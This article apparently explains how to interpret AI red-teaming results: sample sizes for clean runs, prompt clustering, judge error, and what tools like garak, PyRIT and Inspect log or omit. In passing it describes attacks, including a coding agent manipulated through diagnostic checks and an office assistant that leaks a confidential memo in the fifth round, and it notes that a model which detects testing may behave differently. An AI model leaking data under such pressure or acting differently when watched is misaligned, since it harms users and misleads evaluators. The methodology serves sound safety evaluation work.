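In her main examples *q*₀ is half of *q*₁, because claims that a rate has been halved are common in safety reports. With *q*₁ at 1 in 1,000 and 520 prompts, the factor is 0.77. Someone who started with even odds would lower the probability of the worse hypothesis from 50% to 44%, a change that hardly justifies a run. With *q*₁ at 1 in 100 instead, the factor is 0.073 and the probability falls to 7%.

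Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of clean prompts needed to shift the odds by a given amount. The table lists this number and the number needed to keep the risk of false certification below 5%.

| Rate under the worse hypothesis | Halves the odds | Keeps false certification below 5% | Divides the odds by 10 | Divides the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 | 458 | 915 |
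| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses the figures for a rate of 1 in 100 against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. For a harm that common, a clean run of AdvBench's 520 prompts divides the odds by more than ten. She considers this a stronger claim than any developers currently make in their safety documents. For a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000, however, an evaluator who starts from even odds and will release only at odds of 1 to 100 needs 92,097 clean prompts.

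She states the two halves of this argument as theorems. Given a maximum feasible number of trials, a clean run can shift the odds as far as required for harms above a certain rate, but not for rarer ones. With a maximum of 100,000 trials, no clean result can even halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. "Impossibility" in her second theorem is a little strong, since the maximum is an assumption about budgets and a large developer could presumably afford 138,629 automated prompts. Writing that many independent prompts that fit the threat model would be much harder.

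Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company. She claims no mathematical novelty, and readers can check nearly everything in it with a calculator. The harm rates are less secure because she takes them from sparse published estimates, and she calls them "defensible rather than authoritative". The table therefore shows what a test could establish about a harm of a given frequency, but not how frequent the harm actually is.

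The number of prompts needed also depends on what evaluators are testing. If the better hypothesis is that the violation never happens, *q*₀ is 0 and roughly half as many prompts are enough. Comparing two versions of a system takes far more prompts. Evaluators need about 3,679 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fix reduced the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%.

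Prior beliefs about the rate can affect its upper limit as much as the data do. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reconsider an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for X-rays. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and somebody who expected the new one to be about as risky would get an upper limit of 0.11%. Priors meant to express no opinion give limits anywhere from almost 0 to 1.8%, depending on which one is used. The shop would need comparable prior evidence, such as a long record with a similar assistant, to justify a figure far below the one from the rule of three.

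Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious limit can have the opposite effect when it enters another calculation. This can happen when correcting for judge error. Suppose a judge wrongly flags none of 100 harmless responses, so that its false-positive rate could be as high as 3%. If the raw attack success rate is 5% and the judge catches 90% of violations, the corrected rate is 5.6% with a false-positive rate of 0 but only 2.3% with the cautious limit of 3%, which makes the target look safer.

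### A clean run against a run with one failure

How does a clean run compare with a run that finds a single violation? Kaur scores both against the same pair of hypotheses. Converted into factors, her results for 520 prompts are:

| Rate under the worse hypothesis | No violation multiplies its odds by | One violation multiplies its odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
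| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A clean run and a single violation shift the odds equally far when the harm occurs at a rate of about 1.33 in 1,000. If the harm is rarer, a clean run barely changes the odds, while one violation nearly doubles them. The clean run has the larger effect if the harm is more common. The rate at which the two effects are equal is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, and with 100,000 prompts it is about 7 in a million.

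Kaur's description of a clean result "outweighing" a failure is easy to misread. If the violation rate under the worse hypothesis is 1 in 100, that hypothesis predicts about five violations in 520 prompts, and the better one predicts two or three. A single violation is fewer than either predicts, so it also favours the better hypothesis. It divides the odds of the worse hypothesis by about 7, and a clean run divides them by about 14. One violation in 520 counts against the system only if the worse hypothesis's rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000. A clean benchmark still doesn't cancel a known exploit, because the outsider will not choose his next prompt at random.

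### Probes, campaigns and positive controls

Both formulas raise a probability to the power *n*, which is correct only if every trial has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. Adaptive red-teamers deliberately violate this condition, which is why Kaur counts an expert's hundred probes as one trial. A campaign of 100 probes with no successes would give an upper limit of about 3% if each probe counted as a trial, but it gives a limit of 95% when the whole campaign counts as one. Evaluators would need 59 independent campaigns with no successes to reduce that limit to 5%.

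*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) derives limits that hold even for an agent that adapts and remembers, provided that no history of earlier attempts can raise the next attempt's chance of success above a fixed cap. In a red-teaming campaign nobody knows that cap, since testers read the replies in order to raise that chance.

One campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Kaur gives an example in which an expert breaks vulnerable systems 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. If this expert fails once, the odds that the system is vulnerable fall by a factor of 9. A fixed prompt set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. The limit of 95% assumes nothing about the expert's skill, but the factor of 9 depends on the 90% success rate, which Kaur made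 up for the example.

In practice, evaluators have to measure the tool's detection rate with a positive control, a target with a known vulnerability. The shop could run the tool against a test copy of its assistant with the entitlement check switched off. If the tool also reports 0 in 520 for the copy, perhaps because it sends no e-mail or never checks the ledger, its 0 for the real assistant is no evidence that the assistant is secure. In the formula, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are then both 0, so the odds don't change. A few control runs give only a rough estimate of the detection rate; even ten successes in ten runs leave a lower 95% confidence limit of 74%.

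A high success rate on the control is not enough either. Suppose another procedure succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems but also reports success against 85% of acceptable ones, for instance because its judge flags harmless replies. By Kaur's calculation, five clean campaigns with this procedure are slightly weaker evidence than one by the expert above. Evaluators therefore also need an estimate of *q*₀, or at least an upper limit, which she admits is harder to get. The control may also be easier to break than the real target. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave differently, in which case the control overstates the strength of a clean result.

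### Prompts that resemble each other

Fixed prompt sets have a milder version of the same problem, because their authors often write many variants of one template. Kaur applies a correction from survey statistics:

> effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the average number of prompts per template, and *ρ* measures how strongly outcomes within a template are correlated. *ρ* is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if the variants always succeed or fail as a group. If the shop's 520 prompts came from 52 templates with ten variants each, and *ρ* were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 274 independent prompts, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to 1.1%. With 25 variants per template and the same *ρ*, they would be equivalent to about 153, and the limit would be 1.9%.

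Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends models that represent the dependence directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives each template its own success rate. For the 52 templates, this model gives a limit of 0.82%, so the quick formula's limit is too high in this case, but ignoring the templates still makes the limit too low.

The shop can't estimate *ρ* from its own clean run, because when every outcome is zero, the record contains no information about which outcomes would have varied together. The usual formula for clustered error bars also gives zero here, and Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals unreliable in small samples. The estimate has to come from a run with some successes, and the positive control is an obvious candidate.

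Independent studies support Kaur's concern about similar prompts. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) grouped benchmark prompts by similarity and found that treating them all as independent systematically overestimates the effective sample size. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured *ρ* for repeated ratings of the same item by a language model and found values between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Prompts from one template are presumably less alike than repeated ratings of one item, so the shop's *ρ* should be lower. By the same formula, a cluster of any size is worth at most 1/*ρ* independent trials. At *ρ* = 0.1, a thousand variants of one template count for at most ten independent prompts.

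Repeated responses to one prompt form a cluster too, so 20 responses to each of 26 prompts do not count as 520 trials under the rule of three. Repeating each prompt is still useful. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same prompt, and found that one response misclassified about 7.5% of prompts. Even the majority verdict would be too lenient for the shop, because the outsider needs only one success in 20.

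### Failures too rare to sample

*SCARCE* (2026) agrees with Kaur that plain sampling is impractical for extremely rare violations. Like several other recent papers, it looks for methods that get more information from each trial than a yes or no.

Evaluators can divide a task into steps and test each step separately. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on a four-step task, starting each model ten times from a prepared state at each step. Each model failed all 40 of its unguided runs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed these results. Under their assumptions, 40 failures limit the chance of completing all four steps in one pass to about 6 in 100,000, with 97.5% confidence. Evaluators who tested only the whole task would need about 61,000 runs without a success to establish the same limit.

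What the 40 failures imply about a longer campaign depends on what a failed attempt costs the agent. If each step succeeds with a small probability *p* and the agent makes *B* attempts, each at a single step, its chance of finishing is roughly

> B·p⁴ if every failure sends it back to the start
> (B·p)⁴ / 24 if it keeps the steps it has completed

If the agent loses its progress when an attempt fails, the record supports a completion risk of at most 1% for up to 185 attempts. That limit drops to 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress. The shop's owners would have to find out whether partial successes persist, such as a false note that the assistant saves in a customer's file and treats as true the next day.

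Multiplying the success rates of separate steps gives the wrong answer if the steps share a hidden cause. Suppose one property of a campaign decides whether its attempts all succeed or all fail, and a campaign has that property with probability *r*. Two steps in a row then both succeed with probability *r*, but multiplying their separate rates gives *r*². Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates from separate steps can be too low, and so understate the risk.

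*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to elicit the behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. It then extrapolates from these probabilities to the much larger number of queries in deployment. Queries that would all score 0 in an ordinary test can therefore show a risk. These methods could eventually weaken Kaur's second theorem, which concerns counts of successes in independent trials. She says the boundary would move if adaptive methods needed fewer trials for rare harms than her formula requires. But *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as in its infancy, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* needed a new scoring method partly because some estimators return zero.

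### From the tested attacks to other attacks

These limits apply only to attacks from the same source as the tested ones. Let *Q* be the distribution of attacks in the test and *P* the distribution that the shop will face. A clean run limits the success rate under *Q*. To limit the rate under *P*, the shop needs an assumption that links the two, such as that no attack is more than *c* times as common in *P* as in *Q*. The success rate under *P* is then at most *c* times the rate under *Q*. With *c* = 10, the shop's limit of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. If *P* contains attacks that the test could never have produced, no value of *c* is large enough, and the test sets no limit under *P*. The outsider's e-mails may be such a case, since the shop tested only chat prompts.

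Kaur tried to measure how far two well-known attack sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, are from deployment by comparing them with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Prompts within the attack sets were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This shows that the sets do not represent ordinary use, which their designers never intended them to do. It does not show how well they represent real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

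More efficient methods also need a link between test results and deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. *SCARCE* includes part of the link in its question by specifying what fraction of users are attackers. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues must assume that an agent does no better in deployment than when it starts from the prepared states, and they stress that the test does not check this.

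The assumption is most plausible for harms that arise in ordinary use, where the shop can sample last month's messages and expect next month's to be similar. It is least plausible for the outsider, who will reuse any attack he finds that works. An attack that made up one in 100,000 of the possible test prompts could then make up nearly all of the attempts the shop receives. The value of *c* would be close to 100,000, and multiplying the 0.57% limit by that gives a figure above 100%, which excludes nothing.

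## What current tools record and what they leave out

To use any of these formulas, the shop needs to know how many of its 520 prompts got a response, how many were variants of one template, and what kind of attacker they simulated. Tools differ widely in how much of this they save. Even a tool that saves nearly all of it may also produce a shorter file, which other software then imports as the result.

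### garak's three files

garak, a free command-line tool from NVIDIA, tests language models for weaknesses such as data leaks and susceptibility to jailbreaks. Version 0.15.0 was on the Python package index in June 2026. Its probes send prompts to the target, and its detectors judge the responses. Under the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation*, a detector score of 0.5 or higher is a hit.

garak's *Reporting*, part of the official documentation as of November 2026, lists three files for each run. They are a full report with entries for every prompt, an HTML page that summarises the scores, and a hit log that describes only the successful attempts. For each prompt, according to garak's *attempt*, the tool keeps the text, all the responses, every detector's score for each response, the goal, the conversation history and any probe settings that differ from the defaults. No field is reserved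 for what the target did in an application, such as issuing a refund, although a probe's author could put that in the free-form notes. The opening entry of a report holds the garak version, the start time and an identifier for the run, at least in the description by ai-blackteam's *garak export*, the documentation of another tool that copies the format.

In garak's full report, an "attempt" is one prompt together with all the responses to it. By default, garak generates ten responses per prompt, so one attempt can cover ten single executions. It also writes one entry when the responses arrive and another after the detectors have scored them, so 520 finished prompts produce 1,040 entries. Each entry has a status: 0 if garak has not sent the prompt, 1 if it has responses but no verdict, and 2 if it has responses and a verdict. If a run breaks off, the prompts with a 1 but no 2 are the ones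 whose responses were not scored.

The summaries give more than a percentage. In a sample run in garak's *reading the results*, 17 of 20 outputs were fine, a failure rate of 15%. garak also reports both the share of all responses that are hits and a Top-1 rate for *k* responses per prompt, which it calls hit@k. Reporting both avoids much of the confusion between one-shot and Top-1 rates. garak excludes prompts with fewer than *k* usable responses from hit@k, so it gives the number of prompts behind each figure.

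Two of garak's other numbers need more caution. One table breaks the results down by attack technique and attacker's goal, and its denominator counts evaluations, so three detectors applied to 520 responses make 1,560. Treating these as independent trials would lower the upper limit from 0.57% to 0.19%, although no more attacks were run. The confidence intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the run's results. If all 520 results are zeros, every resample is too, so unless garak treats this case separately, its interval for a clean run has no width, which is the same fault as a standard error of zero. The intervals also assume a perfect detector if nobody has measured the detector's error rates.

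The HTML page grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), once on an absolute scale and once relative to other recently tested systems. A good relative grade may only mean that the other systems did badly. garak gives a group of tests the lowest grade among them, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious failure. It can also condense the whole run into a single number, but garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that relying on that number instead of the run report "is a security risk - without exceptions".

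### What a hit log cannot show

Each line in the hit log contains the goal, the prompt, the response, the score and the names of the probe, the detector and the target. A developer who wants to reproduce and fix a failure needs little else. But the log omits the total number of attempts, so three hits could mean a success rate of 1.5% (out of 200 attempts) or 0.0015% (out of 200,000). A reader can review the hits and discard false ones, but can't look for violations that the detectors missed, because those attempts are only in the full report.

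A missing hit log is even harder to interpret. NVIDIA also offers an audit service that produces the same kinds of file, and according to NVIDIA's *Viewing Audit Job Results*, the hit log exists only if the audit found vulnerabilities. If somebody pauses the job, the service provides results only from the probes that had finished. A missing hit log could therefore mean that every probe ran and found nothing, or that only a few probes finished before the pause and those found nothing.

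Importing results into another program can also leave out this information. Security teams use DefectDojo to collect and track vulnerabilities. DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)*, written for garak 0.15.x, instructs users to upload the hit log, not the full report. The import ignores lines that are not hits, including those with the run's settings, and an empty log produces no findings. It combines hits from the same probe, target and detector into one finding, which includes the number of hits but not the number of tries. This design suits a repair list, because failed attacks don't need fixing, but it becomes a problem when a manager sees no garak findings and concludes that the assistant passed.

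Giskard, a tool from the company of the same name, had a similar report in the second half of 2024. Brokman and colleagues examined version 2.14.4 and described an HTML page that grouped successful attacks by type and showed the prompt, the response and the judge's explanation for each. The explanations make a verdict easier to review than a bare score does. But a list of successful attacks doesn't show how many were tried, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it. Giskard may have changed the page since then, so buyers should check that a current report also includes the attacks that failed.

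### Errors, empty replies and skipped tests

When a tool receives no usable response, it can count the attempt as resisted, leave it out of the rate or report it as an error. The hotel's tool counted its twelve timeouts as resisted. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that a timeout or a failed delivery does not by itself show that the target resisted the attack. Their benchmark, in which red-teaming tools attack ten real applications, records failed runs separately from completed ones.

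garak leaves responses that its detectors can't score out of the denominator and counts them separately as "nones". If every response in a category is unusable, garak shows 0/0 and no score, which nobody could mistake for a measured 0%. An empty reply is not always a "none", though. garak has a dummy target that always returns an empty string, and garak marks it as failing tests that require an answer, such as those in which the model should refute a false claim. This implies that silence passes tests in which the model only has to avoid saying something. A broken connection that returns blank text could then look like a very safe model.

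Error messages go into a separate file that continues from one run to the next. A customer who receives only the report doesn't get them, and a tester who has the file must still work out which run each error belongs to. The reasons for skipping detectors have also been missing. Erick Galinkin, one of garak's authors, opened a request to include them. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the request as open in an undated snapshot, so the developers may have dealt with it since.

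Strands Agents, a toolkit for building and testing AI agents, reports errors as a separate category. Its *Reading the report* includes a sample with six attacks, one of which ended in an error. Possible causes include a crashed target, expired credentials and an attacker model that refused to take part. In the last case, the run tested the attacker model's safeguards instead of the target's. The toolkit marks a case as an error only if every attack strategy failed to run on it, so a case can look complete when most of its strategies never ran. The sample also prints a score of 0.00 beside "ERROR", so anyone who averaged the exported scores would count the error as a perfect defence.

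Even a clearly labelled count can mislead. Another sample summary reads "6 attacks · 4 breached · 2 blocked", where the last two figures add up to six only by coincidence. According to Strands Agents, "blocked" counts single conversation turns that the attacker took back after a refusal. The breached attacks include some partial ones, because the default threshold in Strands Agents is low enough to count a target that engaged with the request without committing the full violation.

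No counting rule can settle whether a response blocked by a content filter is a failed attack. The attack failed if the finished product uses the same filter, but if the filter belongs only to the testers' account, the product might have let the response through. The metadata therefore have to identify the filter.

Leaving unusable responses out of the rate is fair only if they resemble the rest. If long attacks time out, the remaining rate describes short attacks. An evaluation tool documented by Drupal, an open-source web publishing project, keeps genuine zeros in the average and drops questions that its graders could not score. As a safeguard, it fails the target if fewer than half of the questions remain, regardless of their scores. Half is a lenient minimum for a security test, because the missing 49% could contain all the attacks that matter, but a fixed minimum is much better than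 none.

Reports can also omit tests that produced nothing. *Reports*, the software company Akka's documentation for its red-teaming feature, describes a text report with up to ten panels. The report leaves out any empty panel and renumbers the rest, so a reader who gets panels 1 to 8 can't tell that two are missing. Printing the two headings with "no tests run" or "no violations found" underneath would take four lines.

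### Conversations, tool calls and run settings

PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for red-teaming. Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that it originally judged a response by searching for a password or the word "Sorry". It now offers language-model judges as well. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *pyrit.score* reference divides the scorers into those that return true or false and those that return a number on a scale, and notes which ones use a language model. One scorer searches for keywords about weaponised anthrax. A PyRIT result reported without the name of its scorer could therefore rest on anything from a word search to a language model's classification. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues reported that version 0.2.2.dev0 had no formal report format but gave testers easy access to the conversations and success rates.

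A transcript is not enough for testing agents. Microsoft's RAMPART also records tool calls. It runs safety tests within pytest, a common program for testing software, and writes a timestamped file at the end. Microsoft's *results and reporting* shows a record of each turn with its verdict and the tool calls that RAMPART observed. The file stores a test's status separately from its safe-or-unsafe result, so the status alone doesn't mark the test as safe. The hotel could use such a record to see whether its assistant tried to open another guest's booking in attempt 117. The booking system may have rejected the request, so the hotel would still want a state check.

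Zhou and colleagues show how much a final verdict can leave out. They used version 0.122.2 of Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, to attack two applications once each. In one run, an attacker sent a coding agent ten messages to try to get a secret key, and the agent never revealed it. The summary of that run is one goal and no successes, but a developer would also want to know what happened in the conversation. The agent agreed to run some harmless-looking diagnostic checks, and the attacker used a result to make a later request more convincing.

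In the other run, an office assistant at first refused to pass on a confidential memo but disclosed its contents in the fifth round. Its reply proves the leak, but to find out how it happened, the researchers needed the messages between the assistant and a second agent that held the memo. The assistant had asked for the information without mentioning who wanted it or that the person's authorisation was in doubt. Neither omission is visible in the public reply. The researchers collected the messages through their own access to the application, independently of Promptfoo's verdict.

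Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores the facts about a run in a log header, separate from the individual test cases. The functions described in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* can filter a folder of logs by their headers without loading the cases, which makes it practical to search many old runs for those with the right settings. As with garak, anyone who wants to use a rate from PyRIT, Promptfoo or Inspect should first find out how that version and configuration counted errors and blocked responses. Rates that treat timeouts differently are not comparable, just as a one-shot rate is not comparable to a Top-1 rate.

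### An 85% success rate with 253 refusals

Complete counts let readers check a summary, as a case study in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (May 2026) shows. The security company Dreadnode used its platform to attack Meta's Llama Scout model. Operators described what they wanted in ordinary language, and an AI agent then selected and ran the attacks. The agent pursued 68 goals, and the paper reports an attack success rate of 85%.

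The table of results lists 674 attacks, of which 401 were full jailbreaks, 20 were partial and 253 were refusals. Full jailbreaks make up 59.5% of the attacks, or 62.5% with the partial ones included. The 85% instead matches the platform's 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. Of those findings, 421 score at least 0.5, the same as the number of full and partial jailbreaks, and the other 152 score between 0.3 and 0.5. It looks as if 152 of the 253 refusals became low-severity findings and were then counted as successes. The paper does not explain the calculation, so this is an inference from the totals, but it is hard to see another reason why they would match.

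A similar error affects the severity figures. According to the paper, 34.4% of the findings are critical, but the 232 critical findings are 34.4% of the attacks and 40.5% of the findings.

The table also doesn't give the number of successful trials out of the 7,727 the platform made, about 11 per attack. It lists 681 assessments but only 674 attacks, and gives no reason for the difference. Combining the 68 goals with three attack types and five ways of presenting the prompt, including leaving it unchanged, would make 1,020 combinations. Dreadnode never claimed to have run them all, but the summary doesn't identify which ones Dreadnode left out.

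The platform keeps traces of every attack, so its operators could answer most of these questions, but a customer might not be able to. The PDF export contains an overview and the top findings. The export for data analysis contains the findings and their trace identifiers, so it presumably omits the 101 attacks without a finding. Operators can also correct a verdict by hand, and the platform then recalculates the rates and records the change. This is useful, but it means the success rate for the same run can change over time, so a report has to state whether people had reviewed the verdicts.

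### The refund run at each reporting level

The next table lists what a reader can find out at each reporting level. It assumes that the records are complete and accurate.

| Reporting level | Did a violation occur? | How often? | Under which attacker? | Did the attack arrive? | Can a reader recheck the verdict? | What did the run never test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary rate | Only according to the judge | Yes, if it gives the unit and the denominator | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
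| Hit log | Yes, if an entry holds up; an empty log settles nothing | Unknown | Known for successful attacks only | Known for successful attacks only | Only the successes, never the misses | Unknown |
| Full attempt log | As far as the replies show it | Yes | Partly, from the prompts and turns | Yes, where there is a response | Yes, against the text | Only by comparison with a test plan |
| Attempt log and metadata | As far as the replies show it | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from some errors and timeouts | Yes, and with the same judge | Shows skipped tests, but not threats that nobody planned for |
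| Attempt log, metadata and state check | Yes, for the effects that the check covers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the check covers incoming messages | Yes, against the application's own records | Shows skipped tests, but not threats that nobody planned for |

Suppose the shop's run had problems that its result of 0 in 520 doesn't show. Thirty prompts timed out. In one conversation, the assistant said it would not give a refund but issued it anyway. In one of the timeouts, it issued a refund and crashed before replying.

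The summary rate is still 0%, because the judge read only the replies and the tool recorded the timeouts as "no violation". The hit log is empty or doesn't exist. If the shop's owners imported the log into a tracker, they would see no findings, just as if they had never run the tool.

With the full attempt log, they can see that only 490 prompts have a response, so the upper limit on the success rate rises from 0.57% to 0.61%, which hardly matters. They can also reread the reply in which the assistant refused the refund, but they will agree with the judge that it is a refusal.

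The metadata show that the tool used only the chat window and skipped every test that needed incoming mail. This is a larger problem, because the run imitated a customer in a chat and not the outsider who worries the owners. The metadata also show that the missing responses were timeouts, so the outcomes of those thirty attempts are unknown.

Only the refund ledger shows the two refunds. It shows none for the other 29 timeouts, but the owners have to check whether those prompts reached the assistant before counting the attacks as resisted. Zhou and colleagues built a similar check of refund records for an online shop. It looks for payments newly marked as refunded during a task that doesn't authorise refunds. Without a comparison to the ledger's state before the run, an old or legitimate refund would count as a successful attack. The check would still miss a gift voucher sent to the outsider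 instead of a refund, because the payments would look normal.

None of the levels includes the employee who knows the refund rules, because the shop never put him in its threat model.

### Labels from OWASP, MITRE and NIST

Many reports label their results with categories from well-known security frameworks. OWASP publishes a list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models, MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and NIST has a framework for managing AI risks. The labels make it easier to sort findings and send them to the right team, but they can also give the impression that a run has tested everything in the framework.

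*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* says that Dreadnode's platform assigns the labels to findings automatically, based on the category of the goal and the type of attack. A label therefore shows how the platform classified a test. The paper claims that this turns findings into "compliance-ready evidence". A confirmed finding is evidence that the target has a weakness of that kind. But because only findings get labels, a category without any could be one where every attack failed or one the platform never tested. The paper's mapping also names only six of OWASP's ten categories, so a report could use every label in the mapping and still leave out four categories.

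A category can also be much broader than the tests in it. Zhou and colleagues distinguish direct prompt injection, in a message to the agent, from indirect prompt injection, in material that the agent reads, but OWASP puts both in one category. The shop could file all 520 chat prompts there and mark the category as tested without having sent a single e-mail. NIST's labels are even less useful for judging coverage, because they refer to activities such as measuring and managing risk.

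DefectDojo labels imported garak results using another catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and describes its mapping as a starting point. The probe's family determines the label. Prompt injection, cross-site scripting and data leaks have their own labels, and all other families share one for improper validation of AI output. Generating malware and agreeing with a false claim therefore get the same label, although they need very different repairs. The severity rating, which is similarly crude, starts from the detector's score and moves up or down a level depending on the probe family. Since many garak detectors can only give a hit the full score of 1.0, most hits end up in the upper levels. A "high" rating may reflect the type of detector more than any harm to the business.

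Labels would be more useful if tools also reported how many tests were run under each one. garak's breakdown by technique and goal comes close, since each cell gives the number of evaluations, the number passed and the number of unusable responses. With the same three numbers for each OWASP category, a reader could at least tell a category with no tests from one with no successful attacks. The counts still wouldn't show how well the tests represent the category, since five hundred variants of one template would produce a high count but cover very little.

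### Reasons to hand over less

Short reports are useful because few people can read thousands of conversations. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes two downloads for this reason. Security practitioners get a spreadsheet with the details of every attack iteration, and executives get a PDF. An executive choosing between two repairs probably needs a ranking more than a transcript. The PDF becomes a problem only if somebody disputes one of its numbers when the spreadsheet no longer exists.

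Storage is a weaker reason to leave data out of logs than it used to be. An agent usually sends the whole conversation so far to the model with every call. If each call adds one message, a simple log of 100 calls stores 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, although only 100 are different. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes how Inspect, from version 0.3.206 onwards, stores repeated messages once and compresses the file more effectively. Logs of typical agent tests shrank to about a tenth of their size, and those of longer tasks shrank much more.

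Privacy is harder to deal with. A test on a copy of the shop's support system may record real customers' names, orders and complaints. Logs can also contain passwords or a model's private reasoning. *Eval Traces and Artifacts*, from the documentation for the small programming library Instructor PHP, describes a policy of saving only a selected part of each execution to disk and leaving out the model provider's raw responses by default. That protects the data, but evaluators who later doubt a verdict can recheck it only against what they saved, so they need to save whatever the judge relied on.

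Full logs can also be dangerous, because an entry for a successful jailbreak contains a working prompt and often the harmful answer. Dreadnode's platform can export successful prompts as training data for making a model safer, but the same file would save an attacker a lot of effort. A vendor can reasonably refuse to e-mail such a file to every customer.

This argument applies most strongly to the hit log, which contains all the working attacks and omits the failed ones, which are usually less dangerous to share and are needed to calculate a success rate. Evaluators who worry about leaks could instead release a line for every attempt with its goal category, status, verdict and time, but no text, and let an auditor read the prompts and responses under supervision. Akka's report does part of this by giving the target's build and the number of attempts and referring readers to a signed bundle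 of evidence stored elsewhere.

A summary can include the missing numbers and still be safe to circulate. The shop's summary could read: "520 chat prompts sent, 490 answered, 30 timed out, 0 flagged by a judge that read only replies; refund ledger not checked, e-mail not tested." That fits on two lines and contains nothing an attacker could copy into a message, though an attacker could learn from it that e-mail was not tested.

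## Tests of the tools' verdicts

According to the shop's two-line summary, the judge read only the replies. How much this weakens the result depends on how many violations such a judge misses. Evaluators can find that out only by comparing its verdicts with a better check. The better check for a chatbot is usually a person who reads the responses, and for an agent that can issue refunds it is the refund ledger.

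### Four tools and 1,045 hand labels

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval (Meta's tool for testing models that write code) against Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o, using about 5,000 attack prompts in total. They labelled 1,045 of the attacks and responses by hand, compared their labels with the tools' verdicts, and reported that misclassification could reach 37%.

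The 37% is a worst case for one tool, garak, rather than an average over the four tools. Garak's largest "margin of error", which here means error introduced by the tool's judge and not sampling error, was 26%. In the detailed results, that maximum occurs only for garak's context-and-continuation attacks (prompts that play on a model's biases) against Command R. Brokman and colleagues write that the 26% corresponds to "a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks", but they don't explain the conversion. The wording suggests that garak missed 37% of the successful attacks, though it could also mean that 37% of all its verdicts were wrong.

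Either way, the figure is based on few labels. The researchers labelled 90 prompts from this category of garak's attacks. If they split these evenly among the four models, about 22 belong to Command R, and 8 errors in 22 would be compatible with a true error rate from 20% to 57%.

Most of garak's error margins were between 10% and 18%. PyRIT and Giskard, which relied more on language-model judges, usually had smaller margins. PyRIT's reached 22.7% for multi-turn attacks on Llama 3, but that category had only 20 prompts. CyberSecEval reported that 10% of its code attacks on Command R succeeded, with an error margin of 19.3%, almost twice the success rate. These figures probably understate the tools' errors, because the researchers left out every response whose outcome was ambiguous, and judges are most likely to be wrong about those.

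Brokman and colleagues also give five examples of mistaken verdicts, four of which are successful attacks that the tools missed. One judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, but the target had used it while agreeing to produce unethical content. A garak detector searched for a certain name followed by a colon and marked a response as safe because it left out the colon. PyRIT's judge marked a response as safe because it contained a refusal, even though it also contained a harmful answer. The one false alarm came from Giskard. Its judge failed a valid refusal to help with hacking because a rule written by a language model required the target to offer users a way to report problems.

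The study tested garak 0.9.0.14, and the tools have changed a great deal since, so the 37% can't be taken as the error rate of a current product. The researchers' proposal is less dated. They want regulators to disqualify a tool from testing for a given kind of vulnerability if its judge falls below a set accuracy on that kind, however many prompts the tool has for it.

### Judges in 2026

Newer judges still miss many violations, and the share they miss varies widely by subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automated evaluators, whose joint verdict matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 jailbreak attempts. False alarms were rare, at 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3.0% for every other model. But the evaluators missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, where they did best.

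The human labels have limits too. The labellers were experienced red-teamers but not subject experts, so they may have labelled a biology response a "real" jailbreak because it looked like harmful help, without knowing whether the instructions would work. The team also re-examined every disagreement between the evaluators and the labellers, with the source of each verdict hidden. This is a sensible way to correct labels, but it can't find cases where both made the same mistake.

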